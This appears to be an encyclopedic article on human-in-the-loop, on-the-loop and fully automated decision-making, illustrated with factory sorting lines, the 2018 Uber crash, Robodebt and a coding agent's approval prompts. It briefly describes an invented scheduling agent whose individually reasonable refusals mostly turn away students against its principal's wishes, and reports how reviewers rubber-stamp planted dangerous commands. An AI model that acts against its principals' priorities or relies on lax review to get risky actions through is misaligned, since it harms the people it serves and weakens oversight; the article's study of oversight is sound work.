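# Human-in-the-loop decisions and full automation: when AI should assist people and when it can decide alone

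## What a decision process is and where a person can stand in it

In human-in-the-loop decision-making, an automated system cannot put a decision into effect until a person acts. A fully automated system decides individual cases by itself, within limits that people set beforehand, and people check its results afterwards. Banks, hospitals, public agencies and manufacturers have to choose one of these arrangements, or something in between, whenever they bring artificial intelligence (AI) into work where a person used to decide. The choice affects how many mistakes the organisation makes, whether anyone notices them, and who is accountable for them.

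A factory line is a good first example because the whole decision is visible. A camera photographs each item as it passes on a conveyor belt. A model, a program that has learned from earlier pictures to tell sound items from faulty ones, uses the photograph to score how likely the item is to be defective. If the score is above a set limit, a piston or a jet of air knocks the item into a reject bin. Otherwise, the item goes on to packing.

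### The four steps

A decision process consists of the steps from receiving information about a case to an outcome that takes effect. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) distinguishes four steps: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. On the belt, the camera gathers information, the model analyses it, the action is chosen by comparing the score with the limit, and the piston carries it out. A loan office goes through the same steps with an application form, a credit score, a yes or no, and a bank transfer.

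An engineer can automate any one of these steps and leave the others to people. *DeltaVisionX* (2026) describes a low-cost sorter for chocolate bars in which a webcam and a laptop inspect and classify the bars, while a separate industrial controller handles the last step, acting, by driving the pistons. A sensor under the conveyor sends a pulse for every small movement of the belt. The controller notes the pulse count when the camera detects a bar and fires the piston once the count has grown by the distance from camera to piston, so changes in belt speed don't matter. The controller could do the same job for an inspector who watched a screen and pressed a key to reject a bar. The last step can also introduce its own errors, because a piston that fires late removes the wrong bar even when the classification was correct. The first step can be automated on its own too. In the prototype of *Deep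 Learning-Based Intelligent Sorting of Potato Tubers and Mineral Impurities*, a light sensor triggers the camera when a potato, a stone or a clod of soil arrives.

Analysing and choosing are harder to tell apart, because in a simple system the model's output looks like the decision. An inspection system that Bosch runs in series production in India shows how much the difference can matter. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (Krishnaraj and Chopade, 2026) reports a test of the system on 380 fuel injector needles, 276 good and 104 defective. Two cameras photograph each needle from 18 angles, and two models mark possible defects. Under the crudest rule, which rejects a needle for a single mark in any picture, the system caught all 104 defective needles but also rejected 159 of the good ones, or 57.6%.

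That figure is plausible because each of a needle's 36 pictures can trigger a false alarm. If each picture had an independent 2% chance of doing so, just over half of all good needles would be discarded.

Krishnaraj and Chopade then put a layer of fixed rules between the marks and the verdict. They took the rules from the factory's existing quality standards. For instance, a small blemish away from the sealing line is acceptable, but more than five in one picture are not. The system now rejected 30 good needles (10.9%) and still caught all 104 bad ones. The models and their marks stayed the same, so the entire gain came from the choosing step. The perfect catch deserves some caution because 104 is a small sample. A system that misses one defective needle in fifty would still catch all 104 about one time in eight.

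### False rejects and escapes

The sorter can make two kinds of error. A false reject is a good item that it removes, and an escape is a defective item that it lets through. Both terms come from industry. According to the trade article *Automated Visual Inspection*, false rejects are a constant problem for drug manufacturers that use fully automated inspection machines. Chip makers use the term "test escapes".

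Moving the threshold, or limit on the score, reduces one error but increases the other. Lowering it makes the piston fire at lower scores, so fewer defective items escape but more good ones go into the bin. Raising it has the opposite effect. The trade-off exists because the scores of good and defective items overlap. A sound item with an odd reflection may well score higher than one with a faint crack, and then no threshold can pass the first and stop the second. If the scores did not overlap, the sorter would make no errors with a threshold set in the gap between them.

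*Integration of deep generative Anomaly Detection algorithm in high-speed industrial line* (Ferrari, Zanarini and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that inspects plastic vials of medicine on a production line. The system cuts the pictures of a strip of five vials into 60 patches, scores each patch, and rejects the whole strip if any patch's score exceeds its threshold. This strict policy lets fewer bad strips through but rejects more good ones. The researchers accepted that trade-off, but had to retune the thresholds afterwards to meet the project's targets.

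Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To avoid that trade-off, the system needs better information or has to make better use of what it has. The rules added at Bosch did this by taking account of a mark's location and size, which the crude rule ignored. Quality Digest, a trade magazine, describes false rejects as historically difficult to cut without making inspection so permissive that it misses real defects.

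The right threshold depends on how much harm each error does and on what happens after the decision. *Evaluating Anomaly Detectors for Simulated Highly Imbalanced Industrial Classification Problems* (2026) contrasts two setups. In the first, a second inspection follows, so a missed defect may still be caught, while a false alarm is simply waste. In the second, the product leaves the system right after screening, so a miss is final. If the test is for dangerous bacteria in food, a miss can put a customer in hospital. The paper also favors methods that output a score over those that output only a label, because a score lets each plant set its own threshold.

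Market prices sometimes show how much missed defects cost. Sportelli, Belcari and colleagues (2026), in *Automated binary classification of hazelnut X-ray images*, cite Italian price quotations from 2025 in which hazelnuts with up to 5% hidden rot fetch about 27% less than those with up to 1%. They leave each plant to work out its threshold from the share of defects it can accept, the amount of good product it wants to keep, and its capacity to inspect rejects a second time. A computer can find the cheapest threshold once it has those figures, but the model's score does not contain them, so a person has to decide how many good nuts are worth losing to stop one bad one.

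False rejects are also easier to count than escapes, because the rejected parts are still in the factory, where an inspector can examine them. *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (2025) reports that chip manufacturers have no accurate way to estimate how many defective chips get past their tests. But Quality Digest notes that false rejects, though easier to count, rarely appear on factory dashboards the way escapes do.

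To count either error, someone must first judge which items are good, so any claim that a machine does better or worse than a person depends on that judgement. In the inspection of injectable drugs, the industry still treats a human inspector's judgement as the gold standard. Automated machines can detect much smaller particles than people can, so they reject items that an inspector has passed, and these count as false rejects even when the particle is real. Experts can also revise their judgements. When they re-examined some of the 799 hazelnuts in the study by Sportelli and colleagues, they changed 15 from defective to healthy. After the same methods were trained and tested again, their measured accuracy changed by up to 3.4 percentage points.

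### Levels of automation

Engineers have long had a vocabulary for the ground between manual work and full automation. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied underwater vehicles with sensors and mechanical arms that a person steers from a distance, with a computer taking over parts of the job. They proposed a scale of ten levels. According to Sheridan's later book *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, the aim was to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or it isn't. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer decides and acts without regard to the person. Four of the levels look like this on the factory line:

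| Level | What the computer does | On the factory line |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Suggests one option | A lamp lights up beside a suspect item; an inspector decides and takes it off by hand |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | The piston waits until the inspector presses a key |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | The piston fires after three seconds unless the inspector presses stop |
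| 10 | Decides and acts, ignoring the person | The piston fires on the score alone |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change in kind, although it is only one increment on the scale. At level 5 the system acts only if a person approves, while at level 6 it acts unless a person vetoes. If the inspector falls asleep, the piston removes no suspect items at level 5 and all of them at level 6.

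At level 5, however, suspect items that nobody condemned go on to packing with the rest unless the belt stops. The inspector can reject items but has no part in accepting them, so any defective item that gets through does so without a human act. Baum and Laux point out more generally that a person's role depends on which process is meant, and that the same person can hold different roles in different parts of one system. Someone who asks whether a line has "a human in the loop" therefore has to say for which decision.

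In the vial inspection that Bioprocess Online (2025) describes, a machine inspected every vial, and people then inspected by hand the ones it had rejected. The machine's cameras were sensitive enough to find particles in the liquid, but they also picked up flaws in the glass, which increased false rejects. Only about 1% of vials in the two products concerned were truly defective. The machine alone decided which vials to take off the line, and people decided which of those were really bad. This arrangement can recover good vials, but it can't catch a defective vial that the machine passed, because no inspector ever sees it. To catch those, the plant would have to put people on the accepted vials, which are far more numerous and contain hardly any defects.

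It is also difficult in law to say where the decision lies. Baum and Laux cite a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision, even though a score looks like analysis done before the choice is made.

Some of the levels are impossible when decisions must be made very quickly. In the industrial machine behind *Employing Hybrid Image Processing for Grape Sorting*, the camera sits about 60 mm from the reject nozzles and the belt moves at about 3 metres a second, so the system has at most 20 milliseconds to decide. At full capacity, about 2,800 berries go past every second. Nobody can approve or veto each berry at that rate, though a person can still stop the belt or change the threshold. Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace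 Control*, similarly say that for aircraft and spacecraft, human approval suits separate actions with long gaps between them, such as planning a trajectory, and supervision suits cases where people may be too slow to approve each action.

A single scale also doesn't show which part of the work the computer does, so Parasuraman and colleagues gave each of the four steps its own level. A line on which the camera and model run unaided but an inspector makes every choice is high on the first two steps and low on choice. A line on which an inspector examines each item and a controller times the piston is low on analysis and choice and high on action. Both lines are partly automated, but they would fail in different ways.

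Parasuraman and colleagues offered their model as an objective basis for deciding what to automate and how far. The 1978 scale was less ambitious. Critics complained that it gave designers no guidance, and Sheridan replies in his book that it was never meant to. Even the later model leaves a lot open. For example, it puts an inspector who presses the approval key every time without looking at the same level as one who studies each item, although this difference greatly affects how many errors get through.

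### The arrangements and the question

Four arrangements cover most of what organisations do. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person acts; for example, the belt halts until an inspector passes or rejects the item. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect by default, but a person can stop or change them. Under full automation, individual decisions take effect without anyone approving them or being able to intervene in time. With AI in the loop, a person makes the decision and AI supplies information, options or warnings, like the lamp at level 4.

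In grape sorting, speed mostly settles who should decide, because people can't judge every berry in the time available. Most other decisions leave time for a person, and then there should be evidence that the person improves the result. Getting that evidence requires counting false positives and false negatives for the machine alone, the person alone and the two together, and roughly estimating how much harm each kind of error does and to whom.

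## Human in the loop, human on the loop and full automation

Comparing a machine's errors with those of a machine and a person together requires knowing what the person can actually do, and the phrase "human in the loop" leaves this unclear. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to three fields in which the person had different roles. In aviation, the person had to prevent unintended harm, and in the debate on autonomous weapons, to authorise consequential actions. In machine learning, the person's answers were used to train the model further. Baum and Laux mention two jobs that both carry the label today. One is an annotator who affects a learning system's future decisions by labelling the examples it is least sure about. The other is a manager who could in theory change a current decision by overruling a program's hiring recommendation.

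### Gates and switches

Baum and Laux use a causal test to distinguish a person in the loop from a person on the loop, based on what happens when the person does nothing. If the process can't produce a decision without the person, the person is in the loop, and Baum and Laux call them a gate. If the process still produces decisions but the person could step in to prevent, change or override one, the person is on the loop, and they call them a switch.

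A human is in the loop when a decision can't take effect without their approval. Suppose a bank's computer does all the analysis and drafts the refusal letter, but the letter can't go out until an officer signs it. The officer is in the loop, even after signing every letter for a year without a change.

A person on the loop who lets a decision pass doesn't change its outcome. Baum and Laux think the watching still serves a purpose, because the person would have stopped a faulty decision. When the person steps in, the outcome depends on them just as it would on a gatekeeper in the loop. The two arrangements differ in the decisions where nobody intervened, so an auditor who looks only at overridden decisions can't tell them apart.

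That is why Baum and Laux see a difference in kind between approval and veto on the automation scale. If the person doesn't respond, the action is blocked under approval but goes ahead under veto. On the factory line, this also changes which error a distracted inspector causes. Suppose the inspector ignores one prompt in ten. If the piston waits for approval while the belt keeps moving, a tenth of the suspect items go on to packing unjudged, and the defective ones become escapes. If the piston fires unless the inspector vetoes, a tenth of the suspect items go into the bin unjudged, and the good ones become false rejects. A maker of brake parts might reasonably accept more false rejects to avoid escapes, while a maker of biscuits might reasonably do the opposite.

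### Correcting now, later or in advance

A person on the loop can correct a process at different times. Baum and Laux call the role synchronous if the person watches the system at work and can intervene at once, for example from a dashboard. In the asynchronous role, the person reads the logs every day or week and changes the settings, which affects only later decisions. In the anticipatory role, the person sets limits before the system runs, such as what it may do without permission. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study, classes its own set-up as asynchronous because people reviewed the system periodically. It predicts that such set-ups will become more common because periodic review can cover more systems.

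A reviewer's role can be synchronous rather than asynchronous even if there is a delay. If a reviewer holds a day's decisions overnight and can strike out any of them before they take effect in the morning, Baum and Laux still count the role as synchronous, "with latency".

Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as a corrective role only if the person sets them for a system in operation, for a particular place of use, and can revise them after seeing the results. These conditions separate the role from ordinary design, since every design choice also restricts what a machine can do later. A reject threshold that a plant engineer reviews every month would qualify, but one that the manufacturer fixed permanently before delivery would not.

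Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, argue that AI agents, which carry out many steps towards a goal on their own, make this role necessary. In their example, the head of a research group has an agent that handles dozens of messages and meeting requests an hour. Approving each action would defeat the purpose of having the agent, and checking overall patterns afterwards may be too coarse. Each time the agent declines a meeting, the refusal is reasonable on its own, but over a week it mostly turns down students, because they tend to ask at short notice. The head would object to that pattern.

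Baum and colleagues' remedy is a written agenda that states the agent's purposes, what it may and may not do, which considerations matter (here, that supervising students ranks high), and when it must hand a case back. The agent works under the agenda, and the head of the group inspects the record and revises the agenda. They want this cycle to repeat because they don't expect anyone to foresee everything. Their argument is philosophical and the example is invented, so it shows what such limits would have to achieve, but not whether busy people would write good ones.

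### What full automation leaves to people

Of the three corrective roles, only the synchronous one can change the decision being made. Reviewing last week's logs can improve next week's decisions, and a limit set in advance shapes every decision without anyone looking at a particular one. A process is therefore fully automated when nobody has to approve its individual decisions and nobody can intervene in time to change them, even if people may still choose the threshold, audit rejected cases and take the system out of service.

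Baum and Laux would still describe the auditor and the engineer as "on the loop". That is compatible with full automation, provided it is clear that they correct the system over time while each individual decision is automatic. Similarly, Hobbs and Li describe a human out of the loop as one who may give initial guidance to a system that then acts independently. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, are stricter, reserving "out of the loop" for machines that never request human input and that nobody can interrupt. Taken literally, that would exclude almost every factory line, because someone can always cut the power. It seems more useful to ask whether anyone can step in before a given item goes in the bin.

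### Four hard cases

A person who must sign off on every decision but spends only two seconds on each is in the loop by the causal test, because nothing happens without the signature. But such a brief look may catch very little. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that when Anthropic's coding agent used to ask users to approve individual commands, they approved 97% of the prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most of the commands were probably safe. So Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers work with the agent and, once in each session, replaced a prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They blocked about 17% of such commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

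The testers weren't working on their own code, so they may have been less careful than they would be at work. Anthropic was also defending a product change, having begun in August 2026 to replace the prompts with an automated check as the default. Even so, a reviewer who lets through six out of seven dangerous commands is a weak safeguard. The causal test can't detect this weakness. The testers were gates throughout, because no command would have run if they had walked away from their desks.

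A veto window can be too short to use. Suppose the piston fires three seconds after a suspect item appears unless the inspector presses stop. If suspect items arrive every second and the inspector needs two seconds to judge one, the inspector can judge at most half of them. The piston fires on the rest before they are judged, even if the inspector officially has a veto over every item. The line is therefore partly on the loop and partly fully automated.

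The self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 is a harder example. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the car's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but first warned the driver 0.2 seconds before, about as long as a person takes to react. A driver who relied on the warning therefore had no usable switch, though one who was watching the road might have braked in time. This driver had been looking down for the last six seconds, after 19 minutes in which she had not needed to do anything. Whether she had a usable switch depends on how much attention one can fairly expect from someone in her position.

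**Emergency braking.** A car's emergency braking system acts before anyone could correct it, so each decision to brake is fully automated. Baum and Laux add that a person who can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it reacts has a corrective role in advance. The same car might wait for the driver to confirm a lane change, which makes the driver a gate. It might also choose its own route unless the driver objects, which makes the driver a switch.

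**Automatic ejection with batch release.** A line ejects suspect items by itself, and a quality manager has to sign before a batch leaves the factory. If the rejects go straight to scrap, ejection is fully automated. Baum and Laux are not entirely consistent about the sign-off. They class decisions that people release "only after batch review" as on the loop, but they also hold that a mandatory sign-off puts a person in the loop. The manager is in the loop for shipping if the batch stays in the warehouse when the manager is off sick, and on the loop if it ships anyway. In either case, a manager who signs for 10,000 items hasn't judged any of them individually. The manager can hold back a batch whose reject rate has jumped from 2% to 9%, but will miss a single cracked item.

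In the car and on the factory line, the label again depends on which process someone is describing. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) makes the same point about hospitals by separating a task layer from an oversight layer. Its radiologist works in both, using the AI's output to do the job and checking that output for mistakes. The same applies to coding agents. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found human approval in 36% of the agent workflows it studied, mostly at steps that were destructive, financial or external, or that ran in live systems. An agent in such a workflow needs approval at a few steps and acts without it in between.

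An organisation can exploit this by pointing to the one step at which a person signs and not mentioning the step that worries its customers.

### How much the person's answer can change

The causal test shows whether a decision needs a person. Chiodo and colleagues ask how much the person's answer can change the decision. They model the person as the "oracle" in an oracle machine, a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source (the oracle) and continue with the answer. The concept comes from computability theory, the branch of mathematics that studies what machines can compute.

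They count only what they call real queries. A question is a real query if different answers leave different sets of possible results. If the program ignores the answer, or every answer leads to the same results, the question doesn't count. The power to halt the machine doesn't count either. This gives three set-ups, which they illustrate with a route planner for a driver:

| Set-up | Real queries | The route planner | Mathematical counterpart |
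|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None; the person can only stop the machine | Offers one route, to take or leave | Total function: the result doesn't depend on the person |
| Endpoint action | One, at the end; the answer is the result | Offers several routes, and the driver picks one | Many-one reduction: the machine turns the problem into a single question |
| Involved interaction | More than one, possibly with no fixed limit | Asks when the driver is leaving, who is coming and so on, and may end up suggesting the train | Turing reduction: later questions can depend on earlier answers |

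Something that is possible in this model may still be beyond a real person. Chiodo and colleagues note that a single choice from a list of 2²⁰ options can replace 20 yes-or-no questions fixed in advance. A driver can answer 20 questions but can't read a list of more than a million routes.

The two schemes disagree about the compulsory yes-or-no sign-off. Baum and Laux place the signer in the loop, since nothing happens without the signature. Chiodo and colleagues call it trivial monitoring, which they equate with a weak form of being on the loop, since the signer can block the result but can't change it. The classification depends on whether stopping the machine counts as a result. A driver who rejects the only route on offer is left with no route. But when a decision has only two outcomes, blocking one often means choosing the other. If an inspector refuses to let the piston fire, the item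 goes on to packing, so the question put to the inspector ought to count as a real query.

Chiodo and colleagues are more persuasive about people who could change the result but never do. They apply their scheme to the SCHUFA case, in which banks used the bureau's scores in deciding on loans. Nominally this was an endpoint action, with the bank making the final choice. But if a bank accepts every applicant above a certain score and refuses everyone below it, a one-line rule could replace the loan officer without changing any outcome, and the arrangement becomes trivial monitoring. The scheme identifies this as empty oversight, whereas the causal test does not. However, applying the scheme requires finding out how the officer really decides, and Chiodo and colleagues admit that it is hard to prove a set-up isn't really a simpler one.

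### How the arrangements fail

Chiodo and colleagues also sort the failures of these set-ups into five groups, from the purely technical to the social. The examples come from their accounts of the Uber crash and the fire at Notre-Dame Cathedral in 2019:

| Where the failure lies | Example |
|---|---|
| The machine | Uber's software had no category for a jaywalker and took the pedestrian for a vehicle, then a bicycle |
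| The workflow | The car's first warning came 0.2 seconds before impact |
| The interface | Notre-Dame's alarm system reported "fire" without saying exactly where |
| The person | The driver was looking down, allegedly at her phone |
| Outside circumstances | Fire alarms in France never call the fire brigade automatically, to avoid false callouts |

When Notre-Dame caught fire, the employee who received the alarm was on his third day in the job. He sent a guard to check the attic, but the guard climbed the wrong stairs. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the system had detected the fire. Every mistake added to the delay because the brigade would not be called until a person acted. An alarm that called the brigade after five minutes unless someone cancelled it would have put the same employee on the loop instead of in it, though this would also have caused some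 false callouts.

The five groups grew out of ethics consultations that one co-author held with more than 25 AI start-ups between 2020 and 2022, and the team then compared the groups with published research. This makes them a sensible checklist, but it doesn't show how common each failure is. Chiodo and colleagues suggest which failures are likely in which set-ups. People who can only stop a machine may get tired, trust it too much or lack the courage to act. A single choice at the end depends heavily on how clearly the screen presents it. Long exchanges can wear people down and hide the fact that many small answers barely affect the result.

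### Responsibility against explanation

Despite these risks, Chiodo and colleagues prefer involved interaction. Each question gives the person a glimpse of what the machine is doing, which splits one large black box into a chain of smaller ones and makes the set-up easier to explain. But they argue that this unavoidably makes responsibility harder to assign. With a single sign-off, everyone knows who approved the result, but after forty exchanges it may be impossible to say which answer or which piece of computation caused the harm.

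The mathematics doesn't prove this, because it describes who asks what and doesn't address who deserves blame. An investigator with a full log could rerun the machine with one answer changed and see whether the outcome changes. Chiodo and colleagues reply that logs may not be enough, since a different answer leads to different later questions, and nobody knows how the person would have answered those. Their reply is good for long exchanges but weak for exchanges of two or three questions.

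The trade-off also depends on the assumption that responsibility has to rest on one decisive act. The paper itself discusses an alternative from a series of British cases, in which workers had developed cancer after several employers exposed them to asbestos, and nobody could tell whose fibres had caused it. The courts held employers liable for having materially increased the risk, and sometimes divided the damages by length of exposure. A court could hold a software maker, an employer and an operator liable in the same way.

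Clear responsibility can also be misplaced, because the person who signs off on a decision is easy to blame even when they weren't responsible for the outcome. After the Uber crash, criminal and civil liability fell on the driver, although the software had misclassified the pedestrian and warned the driver far too late. Chiodo and colleagues cite the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they absorb the blame for a system they barely control.

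### The charge of humanwashing

In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that the phrase "human in the loop" does more harm than good when applied to current decision systems. The title, modelled on "greenwashing", refers to language that shows a system in the best possible light and leaves out the awkward facts.

Wilson and colleagues object partly to the metaphor. A robot has a real loop, in which information flows from the sensors to a controller and commands flow back to the motors. But a loan decision doesn't normally flow back to the sources of the data behind it. Among colleagues, being "in the loop" means being kept informed, usually without having to do anything. Wilson and colleagues argue that the phrase confuses being informed with having control, so a reader may think a person is in charge when that person only receives updates. They accept "loop" for systems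 that keep learning from people's feedback, but point out that such feedback isn't meant as oversight.

Their larger complaint is that the label reassures people without showing what the human can see, when they can intervene, or whether intervening makes any difference. There is some evidence that the label does reassure people. *Ties of Trust* (2025) found that trust in an AI tool rose significantly when people learned that humans were involved, though not when they learned that the humans were data journalists. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), people gave a commenter an average trust rating of 3.69 under the label "Human", 3.39 under "Human+AI", 3.06 under "AI+Human" and 2.93 under "AI". The wording of the label therefore seems to matter, and mentioning a human doesn't always help much, since the gap between the last two ratings is small enough to be chance.

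In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes cases where having a human in the loop would have given false reassurance. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had the authority to override it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff were formally responsible for checking automated debt notices, but many passed them on without properly reviewing them because their targets rewarded volume. The EDPS concludes that where people rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should presume that the decision is automated.

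The causal definitions answer the objection to the loop metaphor well, because gates and switches don't need a return path and so apply to loan decisions as well as robots. They also help expose some false claims. For example, a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden overrides had no switch, even if the rules said otherwise. But the definitions only partly answer the complaint about reassurance, because the two-second sign-off still meets them. Baum and Laux concede this, and reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared and able to monitor a system and intervene to reduce its risks substantially. They think a capable person on the loop may protect people better than someone in the loop who merely rubber-stamps decisions. They don't specify how much reduction counts as substantial.

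An organisation can measure what the definitions leave out. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making* (2026) suggests recording how often people override the system, what share of its errors they detect and how quickly they react. It also asks whether their workload is limited and whether they can halt the whole system without fear of reprisal. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself, since 3% may be right if 3% of the system's decisions are wrong, and far too low if 20% are. Planting known errors, which the checklist also recommends, helps to distinguish these cases. A factory could then report, for example, that an inspector must approve every rejection, has four seconds for each and catches seven out of ten planted errors, which would be far more informative to a customer than the term "human in the loop".

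## AI in the loop: when the person leads and the machine assists

Planting errors to see how many an inspector catches makes sense when a machine proposes decisions and a person checks them. In much professional work, however, a person such as a doctor or judge makes the decision and the program only advises, an arrangement called AI in the loop.

Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) held a conference on "AI in the loop" on 15 November 2022. Its event page, *2022 HAI Fall Conference on AI in the Loop* (2022), summarized the idea as "Humans are in charge; AI is 'in-the-loop.'" Its announcement a month earlier, *AI in the Loop* (2022), criticized AI practitioners' older phrase, "human in the loop", for suggesting a model that runs with little human influence and may occasionally consult someone before a final decision. Russ Altman, a bioengineer and one of the two hosts,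 wanted human control to be the default and autonomous systems a rare exception.

Altman's default is a view about how people should use AI, but the phrase can also just describe an arrangement. Green and Chen (2020) had already drawn nearly the same contrast in *Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. They use "human-in-the-loop" for work in which people help improve an algorithm, and "algorithm-in-the-loop" for work in which an algorithm helps people decide. Researchers studying the second kind should therefore measure the quality of the people's decisions.

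### Videos and steroids

*Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?* (Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues, 2024), a short position paper without experiments, develops the contrast. Its first example is a video recommendation system. A person can help the system by correcting unsuitable content, or sabotage it by supplying bad content. Either way, the system takes in the feedback and chooses what to show.

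In their second example, a physician prescribes steroid tablets to a diabetic patient for pain from a knee injury. An AI system suggests that she reconsider because of the diabetes, since steroids can raise blood sugar. She may answer that the pain is acute and that relieving it matters more. Or she may say that the patient never mentioned the diabetes, and change the prescription.

The recommender decides which videos appear, whereas the physician, not the program, decides which drug the patient takes. The two systems still look much the same on a diagram, since in both a program takes in information from a person and responds with a suggestion. Natarajan and colleagues call the recommender "human in the loop" and the physician's system "AI in the loop". Because "human in the loop" already has another meaning, "AI-led process" is a clearer name for the recommender.

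They also offer a way to test this, which is to ask whether the system would still exist without the AI. In the physician's case, the "full system exists independent of the presence of AI", since she would still see patients and write prescriptions without the warnings, though perhaps with more mistakes. The video system fails the test because nothing would choose the videos if the recommender stopped.

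The test works best when applied to the process as it runs today. Applied to the past, it would classify almost every process as human-led, because people sorted fruit and approved loans long before computers did. A line that sorts 2,800 grapes a second fails the test today, since no crew of inspectors could take over at that speed. The result can also change without anyone intending it. If physicians stop checking for drug conflicts because the software always does, switching it off will leave no one doing a check that physicians would previously have done.

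Baum and Laux describe a harder case, in which a surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display that lays scans, sensor data and an AI's classification of tissues over her view of the patient. She is in charge, because the operation proceeds only if she acts. But the display shows her tissue boundaries she could not otherwise see, so she could not form the same judgement alone. Baum and Laux call this hybrid intelligence. They contrast it with complementary intelligence, as when a judge who could decide without a risk score weighs it against the law and the facts of the case. Without the display, the surgeon might have to stop. Having the final say is therefore different from being able to work without the AI, although Natarajan and colleagues treat them as the same.

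### Control, bias and evaluation

Natarajan and colleagues identify three differences between the two designs. The first is control. An AI-led system generally runs by itself and may ask people for specific help. With AI in the loop, engineers add tools to a process that people already run, such as a summary of information from several sources or a set of possible actions and their likely consequences.

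The second difference is where bias enters. An AI-led system can absorb bias from historical data and from the expert knowledge built into the model. Someone may also deliberately give it bad advice, so its designers have to consider how far to trust each adviser. AI in the loop adds another source of bias, because the person has to interpret the output. A user who trusts the system only when it agrees with them will mostly use it to confirm their own opinion.

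Green and Chen measured a racial bias in how people use risk scores. They asked online workers to predict how likely criminal defendants were to miss their trial or be arrested before it, and showed some of them a model's risk score. When the score was higher than the risk participants would otherwise have predicted, it influenced them 25.9% more strongly for black defendants than for white ones. There was no such difference when the score was lower. An audit of the model alone would miss this gap because it came from how people used the scores. The participants were not judges, so the gap in a real court could be larger or smaller.

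The third difference is evaluation. Engineers can assess an AI-led system by its own output, using measures such as precision (the share of flagged items that are defective) or recall (the share of defective items that are flagged). With AI in the loop, these figures describe only one component. Natarajan and colleagues want evaluators to look at the effect on the person and on the goal of the work, such as patients' health. They consider ablation studies, which remove components to see what changes, useful for AI-led systems and essential for AI in the loop.

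In *From algorithms to action*, van Amsterdam, de Jong and colleagues (2022) warn that models which predict patients' outcomes accurately in validation studies may still cause harm when doctors use them to make decisions. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues describe one way this can happen, the self-fulfilling prophecy. If a model predicts that patients with a certain tumour will do badly, doctors may withhold a treatment that would have helped. The patients then do badly, so the model appears accurate even though its use harmed them.

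### Which tasks suit which design

Natarajan and colleagues sort twelve tasks from six fields:

| Field | Automate | Collaborate |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | Early diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease | Forming a treatment plan |
| Driving | Planning a route | Driving in dense city traffic |
| Logistics | Forecasting shipping costs | Managing inventory |
| Manufacturing | Detecting known quality issues | Quality assurance and compliance |
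| Finance | Detecting fraud | Advising on investments |
| Education | Grading assignments | Updating the curriculum |

"Automate" here means that AI leads the process, but people can still be involved. In fraud detection, for example, AI flags suspicious transactions and people confirm them. In grading, an instructor sets the policy and reviews uncertain cases.

In the first manufacturing task, AI detects known defects automatically and human inspectors confirm corrections if needed. In the second, people design the quality strategy, using patterns that AI finds in the defects. On a sorting line, for example, the model would reject a cracked needle, while engineers would decide how large a blemish is acceptable and whether repeated cracks suggest a worn tool. A model trained to recognise cracks and scratches may miss a kind of defect it wasn't trained on, so someone has to notice the new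 defect and add it to the list of known ones.

The two manufacturing tasks belong to the same job, which Natarajan and colleagues think is typical. They describe the two kinds of problem as nested, with narrow tasks that suit automation inside broader ones that need a person. For example, finding interactions between drugs is a fairly well-understood problem, whereas general medical diagnosis is less clearly defined. Similarly, a program can search code for security holes while engineers make the wider decisions about the software.

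Their reason, that automation works best in well-defined contexts, is more convincing than the image of zooming. Whether one patient should take steroids this week is a narrow question, but answering it means weighing pain against blood sugar. Planning a route across a continent is a much broader problem, but a computer can do it because the roads and the goal are clear. Narrowing a problem helps only if it removes the part that calls for judgement. Even a well-defined task may need a human check if a mistake, such as missing a drug interaction, can be serious enough.

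The Alzheimer's entry fits the scheme badly. Natarajan and colleagues mark early diagnosis for automation, although they give general medical diagnosis as an example of work that needs a person. It also passes their test for AI in the loop, since doctors can diagnose the disease without AI. Their description of the task partly explains the mismatch, because it has AI analysing patient data such as brain scans and detecting anomalies, which is one step in the decision process. To diagnose Alzheimer's, a doctor normally also relies on the patient's history and memory tests, and has to consider other causes. "Flagging anomalies in brain scans" would be a reasonable entry in the automation column, but "early diagnosis" is too broad.

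### One phrase, two vocabularies

By Baum and Laux's definition, the physician with the steroid prescription is in the loop, because no prescription takes effect without her. Natarajan and colleagues say that the AI is in the loop, because she leads. They use "human in the loop" for the inspectors who correct a defect detector only when needed. Baum and Laux would say those inspectors are on the loop, because the detector keeps deciding if they do nothing.

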